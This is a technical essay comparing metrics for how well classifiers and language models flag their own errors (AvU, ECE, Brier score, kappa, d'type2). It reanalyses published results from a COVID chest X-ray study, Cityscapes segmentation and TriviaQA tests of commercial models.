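Asgharnezhad and colleagues computed four of the five scores in their study of COVID-19 detection. They used 522 chest X-rays collected in Iran, 391 from COVID-19 patients and 131 from people without the disease, some of whom may have had other illnesses. They trained on three quarters of the images and tested on the rest.

This is very little data for a deep network, so they started from one already trained on thousands of other chest X-rays. Across 100 training runs, this averaged 93.9% accuracy and worked better than starting from a network trained on everyday photographs.

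They estimated uncertainty in three ways. Monte Carlo dropout is the method of repeated passes that Mukhoti and Gal used. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and theirs had 30, which differed in the number and size of their layers. Ensemble Monte Carlo dropout combines the two by running every network in an ensemble repeatedly. For all three, they measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction.

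After plotting the four scores for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, Asgharnezhad and colleagues settled on 0.3 as a good compromise. With two classes, an entropy of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 for the favoured class, or about 0.95 if the study used logarithms to base 2. The networks therefore had to be quite sure of a diagnosis to avoid a flag. At this threshold the results were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AvU |
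|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.151 | 77.8% |
| Ensemble Monte Carlo dropout | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.194 | 76.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.833 | 0.704 | 0.119 | 71.2% |

The paper concludes that the ensemble is best on AvU. The ensemble ties with Monte Carlo dropout on sensitivity, and ensemble Monte Carlo dropout has the highest precision, so the paper's claim that the same pattern holds for the other scores is not quite right.

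Raising the threshold increased AvU, specificity and precision but lowered sensitivity. The threshold with the best AvU would have flagged few of the errors, which is a good reason not to choose a threshold by AvU alone.

### Why precision is low when errors are rare

All three methods flagged most of the errors, but between 81% and 88% of the flagged images had a correct diagnosis. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call this "an expected pattern for models with high accuracy". Correct diagnoses greatly outnumbered wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced more flags than the errors did.

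The effect is easy to see if the example model keeps its sensitivity of 0.70 and its specificity of 0.90 while its number of errors changes:

| Errors per 1,000 answers | Flagged errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 0.07 |

The flags separate right from wrong answers equally well in every row, but ranking these four models by precision would put the least accurate one first.

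A network that makes few errors can still have high precision if its specificity is high enough, so Asgharnezhad and colleagues overstate when they write that high accuracy makes flagged errors "always much smaller" in number than false alarms. At their ensemble's accuracy, a specificity of 0.96 would have been enough for about half the flagged predictions to be errors.

Flags with low precision can still be useful. The precision of 0.151 should be compared with the ensemble's error rate. The study does not report that rate directly, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

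### Reconstructing the counts

The study does not report its four counts, but the ensemble's scores are enough to work them out. The steps below are a reconstruction, not published data.

A sensitivity of 0.833 fits five errors flagged out of six. If these 5 flagged errors are 15.1% of all flags, there were about 33 flags, 28 of them false alarms. A specificity of 0.776 means these 28 were 22.4% of the correct diagnoses, which gives 125 correct diagnoses and leaves 97 unflagged. The total is then 125 + 6 = 131 images, which matches the expected test set size of a quarter of 522, or 130.5. Ten errors flagged out of twelve would give the same sensitivity, but the other counts would also double, and the test set would need 262 images.

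| Ensemble, reconstructed | Certain | Uncertain (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97 | 28 | 125 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 98 | 33 | 131 |

These counts give an AvU of 77.86% and a precision of 0.1515. The published values are 77.8% and 0.151, so the table seems to cut off extra digits instead of rounding them. For ensemble Monte Carlo dropout, the same method gives counts of 93 (accurate-certain), 29 (accurate-uncertain), 2 (inaccurate-certain) and 7 (inaccurate-uncertain), which match all four of its scores. For Monte Carlo dropout, the closest counts are 88, 37, 1 and 5, in the same order. They match every score except AvU, which is 71.0% from these counts and 71.2% in the study.

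The journal version of the study states that each experiment ran 100 times with different random seeds. This is evidence against the reconstruction, because an average over 100 runs would not normally match whole numbers from a single test set. But the close fit suggests that the table shows one run.

On these counts, the ensemble's error rate was 6 in 131, or 4.6%, so a flagged image was about three times as likely to be wrong as an average one. A doctor who reviewed the 33 flagged images would find five of the six errors. The doctor would have to review about 109 randomly chosen images to expect to find as many. AvU does not reflect this benefit, since a network that flagged nothing would have scored 95%.

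### Scores that rest on a few errors

The reconstructed counts provide little evidence for the ensemble's sensitivity of 0.83, because the ensemble made only six errors and flagged five of them. Flagging one fewer would have lowered the score to 0.67, and flagging one more would have raised it to 1.

A confidence interval expresses this. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would include the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared ways of calculating such intervals for programs that sort texts into categories. With small samples or scores near 1, the textbook method, the Wald interval, often produced intervals that included the true value much less frequently than they should. For the ensemble's sensitivity, the Wald interval would run from 0.54 to 1.13,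 although sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

The Wilson interval was among the methods that did better:

(n p + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(n p (1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

Here p is the observed score, n is its denominator, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the middle of the interval towards 0.5, more strongly when n is small. For sensitivity, n is the number of errors, not the number of images. With p = 5/6 and n = 6, the result is 0.70 ± 0.27, or 0.44 to 0.97. The ensemble may therefore miss more than half of its errors, or almost none of them.

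| Ensemble score | Counts | Value | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when certain | 97/98 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Uncertainty sensitivity | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Uncertainty specificity | 97/125 | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Uncertainty precision | 5/33 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| AvU | 102/131 | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

The flags almost certainly carried some information about the errors. If the 33 flags had fallen on random images, the chance of catching at least five of the six errors would have been about 0.4%. This figure is probably somewhat too low, since Asgharnezhad and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing its results. The study cannot establish how large a share of errors the ensemble would flag in a hospital, or whether it is better than the other two methods. Its lead over ensemble Monte Carlo dropout in AvU, 77.8% against 76.3%, is a difference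 of two images. That method's sensitivity of 0.777 is based on nine errors and has an interval of 0.45 to 0.94, which overlaps almost entirely with the ensemble's.

The problem is worse for more accurate models, because they produce fewer errors to study. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.8 to within about 0.1 takes around 60 errors. At the ensemble's error rate, collecting that many would take about 1,300 test images, ten times as many as the study had. The evaluator could add harder cases to collect errors faster, but precision and AvU would then no longer describe ordinary use, and errors on those cases may be easier or harder to flag than the usual ones.

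A large number of observations can also be misleading if they are not independent. Anglin found that intervals for texts were accurate only after adjusting for texts that shared an author. Neighbouring patches of a photograph have the same problem, since a network that mislabels one patch of a truck will probably mislabel the next. A thousand inaccurate patches from ten photographs may be little better as evidence than a few dozen separate errors. Repeated training runs don't solve this. They measure how much a score depends on the random seed, but the 100 runs of the X-ray study all used the same 522 images.

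## What the scores show that accuracy and calibration error do not

Two imaginary models, X and Y, each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. X states 80% confidence on every answer. Y states 95% on 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% on the other 200, of which 40 are right. Both models have 80% accuracy and an ECE of zero, because each stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence level that are right.

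X gives no help to a user looking for its 200 errors. With Y, the user can check the 200 low-confidence answers and find 160 errors. If confidence above 50% counts as certain, the four counts bring out the difference:

| | n_ac | n_au | n_ic | n_iu | Uncertainty sensitivity | AvU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Y | 760 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

A model can be much worse than X and still have an ECE near zero. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence in every answer.

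The counts can also miss poor calibration. Suppose Y states 99% instead of 95%, and 45% instead of 20%, on the same answers. Every answer stays on the same side of the 50% cut, so the counts do not change, but ECE rises to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.08. A user who accepts the 800 answers marked 99% would expect about 8 errors and get 40. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar objection to measures that only rank answers by confidence, since they do not show whether the numbers themselves mean anything. This objection is serious if the user acts on the numbers, for instance to decide whether an error is likely enough to justify a check, but it matters much less if the user only sees flags.

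The counts can also miss a useful confidence signal if the threshold is in the wrong place. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two models. The first always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, and states 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. The second model's confidence identifies every error, yet its ECE is 0.16 and the first model's is zero. With a threshold of 50%, every answer from both models counts as certain, so the first model also has the higher AvU, 0.90 compared with 0.80. A threshold of 70% would give the second model a perfect AvU.

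### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to repair calibration, and it can lower ECE without making errors any easier to find. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

If a network assigns logits of 4, 2 and 0 to cat, dog and fox, its confidence in cat is 0.87 at temperature T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. The prediction is still cat, so accuracy does not change. Evaluators usually choose the T that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. They could also choose the T that gives the best AvU, as Krishnan and Tickoo did.

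*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced temperature scaling for neural networks, found that fitting a single temperature often worked better than more complicated corrections. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied the method to four language models that judge whether content is harmful. The fitted temperatures averaged between 5.7 and 8.1, so the models had been very overconfident. ECE fell by a factor of between 3.5 and 6, for example from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B.

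With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of answers by confidence, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one still does afterwards. With three or more classes, the order can change somewhat. For example, a prediction with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has 0.88, but at T = 4 their confidences are 0.51 and 0.60. *EpiCaR* (2026) treats the ranking of answers as unaffected by temperature, but this is only approximately true with three or more classes.

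The effect of raising T on the four counts depends on how the evaluator sets the threshold. If the threshold stays at 70%, the network's answer of cat becomes uncertain when T goes from 1 to 2. If the evaluator instead always flags the least confident half of the answers, the flagged answers stay almost the same.

Grimbly gave language models 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. It then calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. Across seven models the share was only 7.6%, and this is a best case because the calculation picks the threshold after seeing which answers are right. Grimbly then recalibrated the models with Platt scaling, which passes the confidence scores through a fitted curve that keeps their order. ECE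 in the African languages fell, but the share of questions the models could safely answer stayed the same.

### The Cityscapes experiment

Mukhoti and Gal argued that temperature scaling makes ECE useless for choosing between networks. They compared three versions of DeepLab-v3+, a network that labels each pixel of an image, on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The first version was deterministic. The second used Monte Carlo dropout, with four layers that each switched off units at random at a rate of 0.5. The third used Concrete dropout, in which the network learns these rates during training. The two dropout versions labelled 95.3% and 96.5% of pixels correctly.

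With predictive entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and its mean on the validation set as the threshold, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy when certain | Uncertainty sensitivity | PAvPU | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 4.7 | 0.018 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 | 3.1 | 0.016 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 | 3.2 | 0.017 |

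The networks had almost the same ECE, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin was also similar, between 0.18 and 0.20. Their other scores differed widely. The deterministic network failed to flag 29% of its inaccurate patches, while the Concrete dropout network failed to flag 9%. Mukhoti and Gal concluded that calibration measures could not show which network to choose or detect when a network is "guessing at random", and that their own scores could.

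The scores suggest that the dropout networks caught more errors than the deterministic network with fewer false alarms, which a different threshold alone could not achieve. If each row of the table comes from one pooled set of patches, the three scores imply that the deterministic network flagged about 35% of accurate patches, compared with 22% for Monte Carlo dropout and 21% for Concrete dropout. These are estimates, and the published scores do not fit a single pooled table perfectly.

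The scores were a less clear guide to which uncertainty measure to use. Mutual information flagged fewer errors than entropy but raised fewer false alarms, and it had the higher PAvPU (0.827 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.853 for Concrete dropout). Someone choosing by PAvPU would pick mutual information and miss about three times as many inaccurate patches as with entropy.

### How far the experiment supports the conclusion

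Mukhoti and Gal compared ECE only after temperature scaling, which is meant to remove miscalibration, so it is not surprising that the three networks had similar ECEs. The deterministic network needed a temperature of 4.7, against 3.1 and 3.2 for the others, so it was probably more overconfident before scaling. ECE measured before scaling might well have ranked the networks in the same order as PAvPU. The results therefore support only the conclusion that ECE does not separate the networks after recalibration.

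ECE missed the difference between the street-scene networks because it does not measure, for deterministic or Bayesian networks, how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. Mukhoti and Gal's explanation is also too broad. They write that ECE relies on a network's output probabilities, which cannot capture epistemic uncertainty. That is a reasonable criticism of a single pass through a deterministic network, but the dropout networks average many passes, and disagreement between passes lowers the confidence of the average. ECE works on these averages as on any other probabilities, and Mukhoti and Gal computed it for both dropout networks. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, likewise compared the calibration of Bayesian methods, which here include dropout, with that of non-Bayesian ones.

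The experiment also does not show that a network needs random passes to flag its errors well, because the deterministic version was at a disadvantage: its uncertainty came only from the entropy of its output. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) used the same three scores to test another way of getting uncertainty from a deterministic network, on a different image collection, Pascal VOC. This method beat both Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble on all three scores at most of the thresholds.

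### The Brier score

The Brier score also uses stated probabilities, and unlike ECE it does separate X from Y. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. X's 800 right answers each contribute 0.2², or 0.04, and its 200 wrong answers each contribute 0.8², or 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Y scores 0.07. The altered Y, which states 99% and 45%, scores 0.084, so the change also affects the Brier score, though it left the four counts the same.

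It can do both because it contains three separate quantities, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 for weather forecasts. If all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, then:

Brier = Σ_k (n_k/n)(conf_k − acc_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/n)(acc_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

n_k, conf_k and acc_k are the size, confidence and accuracy of group k, and a is the overall accuracy. The first term, reliability, is a squared version of calibration error. The second, resolution, is large when accuracy varies widely between groups. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

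| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Y | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.070 |
| Y stating 99% and 45% | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.084 |

ECE corresponds only to the first column. If the only groups are the certain and the uncertain answers, the evaluator can calculate resolution from the four counts alone, so both versions of Y have the same resolution.

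The last term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that if two models state 100% on every answer, the more accurate one gets a better ECE and Brier score, although neither model's confidence carries any information. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% would score 0.0475, better than Y, but its user couldn't tell from the stated confidence which answers were wrong.

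In the published results of *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 on the 200 multiple-choice questions, a tie that the third term helps to explain. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every answer would have given it a score of about 0.143. Claude was right 76.0% of the time, so stating 76.0% on every answer would have given it 0.182. By this reckoning, varying its confidence lowered Claude's score by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040. Gemini matched Claude's score by getting more answers right.

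### Language models ranked in different orders

The difference between X and Y also appears in tests of real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three confidence signals in small Qwen2.5 models, using the same 842 questions on facts and mathematics. The signals were the model's stated confidence, the output of a small classifier that read the model's internal state, and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

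| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on internal state | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE ranks the signals in the reverse order of the other two measures. 28% of the answers were right, and after recalibration stated confidence mostly stayed near that figure. It never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. The four counts would not have been very informative about this signal either with a cutoff at 50%, because nearly every answer would have counted as uncertain.

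ConfidenceBench shows a similar reversal, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 having a lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141) but a worse Brier score (0.183 against 0.149). Opus was more accurate, which accounts for about half of the gap in Brier scores. Its calibration was worse, so the rest of the gap is probably because its confidence separated right from wrong answers better.

ECE can also change substantially without any change in a model's ability to recognise its errors. Developers often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examined a case in which this raised the ECE of a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, by 0.154 on yes-or-no questions. The model could not tell which questions had yes as the correct answer. Yes was correct for 62% of them, and the model answered yes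 to 58% before compression and 19% after. Once the evaluation corrected for this shift, ECE was slightly lower than before compression.

The largest of these comparisons is by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*. They collected 347,496 written solutions from six language models, to problems in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. They then tested ways of predicting whether each final answer was right. Their results include AUROC2, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. They treat right answers as the positive class, so their "specificity" appears to be what is here called uncertainty sensitivity, and their "accuracy" to be AvU:

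| Method | ECE | AUROC2 | Uncertainty sensitivity | AvU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN, which reads the full solution | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.29 | 0.677 |
| ETTIN-HGA, which also models its steps | 0.148 | 0.670 | 0.28 | 0.689 |
| GNN-CD, which follows confidence from step to step | 0.174 | 0.651 | 0.52 | 0.663 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.14 | 0.586 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues offer thin evidence for a persistent trade-off between calibration and separation. They describe one because different methods came first on ECE and AUROC2, but ETTIN-HGA, which had the best ECE, was only 0.002 behind the best AUROC2. That difference is far smaller than the variation between language models.

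The sensitivities differ much more. The two ETTIN methods scored best on ECE, AUROC2 and AvU but flagged fewer than a third of the errors, while GNN-CD flagged about half. These figures are averages, and sensitivity varied widely between language models. ETTIN could probably match GNN-CD with a stricter threshold, since its confidence ranks the answers slightly better. But a user relying on its flags at the published threshold would have missed most of the errors, and could not have known this from its ECE or AUROC2.

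### Which advantages belong to the four counts

The Brier score also distinguishes X from Y, through its resolution term, and so does AUROC2, which is 0.5 for X and 0.875 for Y. Mukhoti and Gal were right that ECE is not enough, but an evaluator who has confidence scores can supplement it without the four counts.

The counts can use a plain yes or no. When Park and colleagues asked models whether they knew an answer, the replies contained no probability to compare with accuracy. An evaluator could treat yes as 100% and no as 0%, but ECE would then penalise the model for percentages it never stated. The counts also work with entropy and mutual information, which are not probabilities of being right. AUROC2 can use these too, but ECE and the Brier score cannot unless the evaluator converts them into probabilities.

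The counts also show how much checking a particular threshold requires and how many errors it misses. Y's user checks 200 answers, finds 160 errors and misses 40. These numbers cannot be recovered from a Brier score of 0.07 or an AUROC2 of 0.875, because both scores are compatible with many different numbers of checks and missed errors. A hospital or company needs the counts at the threshold it will apply to decide whether the flags are worth using.

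## How a model's accuracy changes its score

Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that gets more answers right but is no better at recognising its errors. The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) will usually change anyway, because it depends on accuracy as well as on the flags. Accuracy × specificity is the share of answers that are accurate-certain, and (1 − accuracy) × sensitivity is the share that are inaccurate-uncertain, so:

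AvU = accuracy × specificity + (1 − accuracy) × sensitivity

A model that never flags an answer has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its AvU equals its accuracy. The imaginary model from the first section has an accuracy of 0.80 and an AvU of 0.86, so its flags raise its AvU 0.06 above this never-flagging baseline.

If the model's accuracy rises to 95% while its sensitivity stays at 0.70 and its specificity at 0.90, its AvU becomes 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.89. That is higher than before, but the model would score 0.95 if it flagged nothing.

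AvU minus accuracy equals (n_iu − n_au) / n, because both scores count the accurate-certain answers. AvU therefore exceeds the accuracy baseline only when the model flags more wrong answers than right ones, which means an uncertainty precision above 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, this requires accuracy below 87.5%. At 99% accuracy, a model that flags 70% of its errors falls below the baseline if it also flags more than about 0.7% of its correct answers.

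Published scores often fall below the baseline. The chest X-ray ensemble had an AvU of 0.78 against a baseline of 0.95. The three Cityscapes networks had a PAvPU between 0.66 and 0.80, against baselines of roughly 0.90 to 0.92 if each network's scores come from one pooled set of patches.

Flags can still be useful when the score is below the baseline. AvU counts a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad, but a user who can check an answer in a few seconds would probably accept several false alarms for each error found. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the same problem for ordinary classifiers. In its example, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A screening model that finds 80 of them has an accuracy of 0.949, while a rule that calls every case negative has an accuracy of 0.990.

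### Three commercial models on TriviaQA

The three commercial models that Park and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, all from 2025, also fall below their baselines. The last two columns below are derived from the published figures:

| Model | Accuracy (the baseline) | AvU | Difference in points | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | −0.6 | 23% | 5% |
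| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | −2.0 | 12% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | −11.3 | 48% | 16% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes to 82.2% of the questions, and 4.35% of those answers were wrong, which is 3.6% of all answers. It said no to the other 17.8%, and 18.2% of those answers were wrong, which is 3.2% of all answers. The errors add up to 6.8% of all answers, which agrees with the published accuracy. The model therefore flagged 48% of its errors (3.2 / 6.8).

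All three models would have scored higher by always answering yes. Park and colleagues warn that a model with 90% accuracy can reach an AvU of 90% this way, and they attribute Gemini's high score mainly to its accuracy and its tendency to answer yes.

AvU also ranks the models in the reverse order of the share of errors they flagged. Out of 1,000 questions, someone relying on Claude's flags would check 178 answers and miss 36 errors. With Gemini they would check 37 and miss 65, and with GPT 5.2 they would check 74 and miss 113. Gemini's flags might suit someone with little time to check answers, but Gemini ranks first in AvU mostly because it was often right.

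### Correcting for chance

Several older statistics try to remove the agreement that a model would get without any knowledge of its errors.

Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to compare two people's ratings, subtracts the AvU expected if the same number of flags fell at random:

κ = (AvU − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = p(accurate) × p(certain) + p(inaccurate) × p(uncertain)

In the running example, p_e is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22, or 0.668. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.58, so the flags achieve 58% of the possible improvement over chance.

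The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between correctness and certainty, with each coded as 1 or 0:

φ = (n_ac × n_iu − n_au × n_ic) / √(n_accurate × n_inaccurate × n_certain × n_uncertain)

Here the correlation between flags and errors is 96,000 / 165,698, or 0.58 again. Machine-learning papers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 0 when the flags are unrelated to the errors and 1 when they mark every error and nothing else.

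Youden's index is simpler:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0.70 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.60. A model that flags everything, flags nothing, or answers at random has an index of zero on average.

These statistics respond differently when only accuracy changes. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.70 and specificity at 0.90 throughout, and includes type 2 d-prime (d'type2), explained below:

| Accuracy | AvU | Kappa | Phi | Youden's index | d'type2 |
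|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1.81 |

Kappa and phi correct for chance but still depend on accuracy. They fall as errors become rare because false alarms then make up most of the flags. AvU rises as errors become rarer, so a developer comparing an old model with a more accurate one could report progress or decline depending on the metric. Youden's index and d'type2 stay the same because they use only sensitivity and specificity.

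A user of the 99% accurate model would find that most flags are false alarms, and kappa and phi correctly reflect that. But they are unsuitable for comparing how well models with different accuracies recognise their own errors.

### Type 2 d-prime

Youden's index has a different weakness: it depends on how readily a model reports uncertainty. Type 2 d-prime aims to remove this influence. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how willing they are to say they did. "Type 2" means that people, or models, are judging their own answers.

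The theory assumes that every answer comes with some internal level of confidence. Among correct answers these levels follow a normal distribution, and among wrong answers they follow another with the same spread but a lower average. The model reports certainty when the level exceeds a threshold. Type 2 d-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d'type2 = Φ⁻¹(p(certain | accurate)) − Φ⁻¹(p(certain | inaccurate))

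Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The formula for d'type2 is Φ⁻¹(specificity) − Φ⁻¹(1 − sensitivity). Psychologists call 1 − sensitivity the false-alarm rate, but here a false alarm means a flag on a correct answer. In the running example, d'type2 is Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.30), or 1.28 + 0.52, which is 1.81 if rounded only at the end.

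Suppose this model's threshold for flagging rose until it flagged only 1% of its correct answers. If the theory's assumptions hold, it would then flag about 30% of its errors. Its Youden's index would drop from 0.60 to 0.29, but its d'type2 would still be 1.81. Park and colleagues treat d'type2 values near zero as chance, 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

For the commercial models, the statistics other than d'type2 are again derived:

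| Model | Kappa | Phi | Youden's index | d'type2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Gemini ranks first on AvU and last on all four of these statistics. Claude and GPT 5.2 are nearly tied on d'type2, which suggests that they separate right from wrong answers about equally well and that Claude flags more readily. Claude scores higher on Youden's index and GPT 5.2 scores higher on kappa and phi, so an evaluator could make either one the winner by choosing the statistic.

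Park and colleagues also report a case in which accuracy changed greatly but d'type2 barely did. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, about invented events, and it got 1.5% of the answers right. They then trained it on half of the questions and answers, without teaching it to judge its own knowledge, and its accuracy rose to 51.6%. AvU fell from 76.2% to 53.9%, while d'type2 went from 0.23 to 0.20. Even the 76.2% was a poor result, because flagging every answer before the training would have given an AvU of 98.5%. At very low accuracy, the baseline to beat is always flagging instead of never flagging.

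When accuracy is low, AvU depends heavily on how often the model answers yes, as the same model's results in other languages show. On the same questions translated into Korean and Spanish, it was right 3% of the time in Korean and 10% in Spanish. AvU was 73% in Korean and 24% in Spanish, even though d'type2 was higher in Spanish (0.49, against 0.27 in Korean).

### Doubts about d-prime

In their review *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call the assumption of equal spreads "highly problematic" for type 2 judgments, which are people's judgments of their own answers. They cite a mathematical result that if the assumption holds for the original task, the confidence levels of correct and wrong answers must have different spreads and distributions that are far from normal. They also cite simulations in which a version of type 2 d-prime changed with people's general tendency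 to report high confidence, which it should correct for.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's confidence levels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong answers, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for correct ones. With a threshold of 1.5, the model reports certainty on 50% of its correct answers and 7% of its wrong ones, and d'type2 is 1.5. With a threshold of −1, it reports certainty on 95% of its correct answers and 84% of its wrong ones, and d'type2 drops to 0.67, even though its confidence levels separate correct answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases.

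Gemini said yes to 96% of the TriviaQA questions, so part of its low d'type2 could come from this effect. We can't tell from the published figures, because the spreads can't be estimated from a single yes-or-no threshold. For four small language models, Cacioli avoided assuming equal spreads by estimating their ratio from graded confidence and using a version of d-prime that allows them to differ.

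The formula also fails at the extremes. If a model never flags a correct answer, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models could tell items they had imagined from items they had been shown, handled this with a log-linear correction. The usual form adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A model with no flags on 800 correct answers then has a rate of 800.5/801, which Φ⁻¹ converts to 3.2. With no flags on 80 correct answers, the result is 2.5. The two results differ only because the tests differ in size. In the *Reality Monitoring* experiment, every model identified nearly all of the imagined items, so differences in ordinary d-prime reflected only how often models wrongly claimed to have imagined items they had been shown.

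### Whether easier questions make errors easier to recognise

The calculations so far changed accuracy and held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice all three may change together. Fleming and Lau give the extreme example of a person who guesses blindly between two options. Half of the guesses are right, but only by luck, so nobody could expect the person to be more confident in those than in the wrong ones.

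Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from earlier experiments in which people did two-choice tasks. Three of the datasets, with 20, 466 and 484 participants, included questions of varying difficulty. From the hardest to the easiest questions, phi rose by an average of 1.34 standard deviations and the type 2 ROC area (AUROC2) by 2.29. In the table above, phi falls as accuracy rises, so people's ability to separate their right and wrong answers must have improved enough to more than offset that fall.

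Rahnev also tried to correct each measure for task performance, either by dividing it by the value that signal detection theory predicts for someone with the same performance or by subtracting that value. Division worked fairly well, leaving phi with a small effect of −0.17 in the opposite direction. Subtraction overcorrected more, with an effect of −0.30 for phi, and all five measures corrected this way got significantly worse on easier questions in all three datasets.

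*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) likewise argues that two language models may differ in how well they separate right from wrong answers only because they differ in how well they perform the task. This objection is strong for multiple-choice tests, where many correct answers may be lucky guesses. It probably matters less for TriviaQA, where a model that doesn't know the name of a city is unlikely to guess it. Still, using the same formula for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. GPT 5.2 and Claude have nearly equal d'type2 scores (0.94 and 0.95), but they may differ in how well they can recognise errors, because Claude got fewer than half as many questions wrong and its remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

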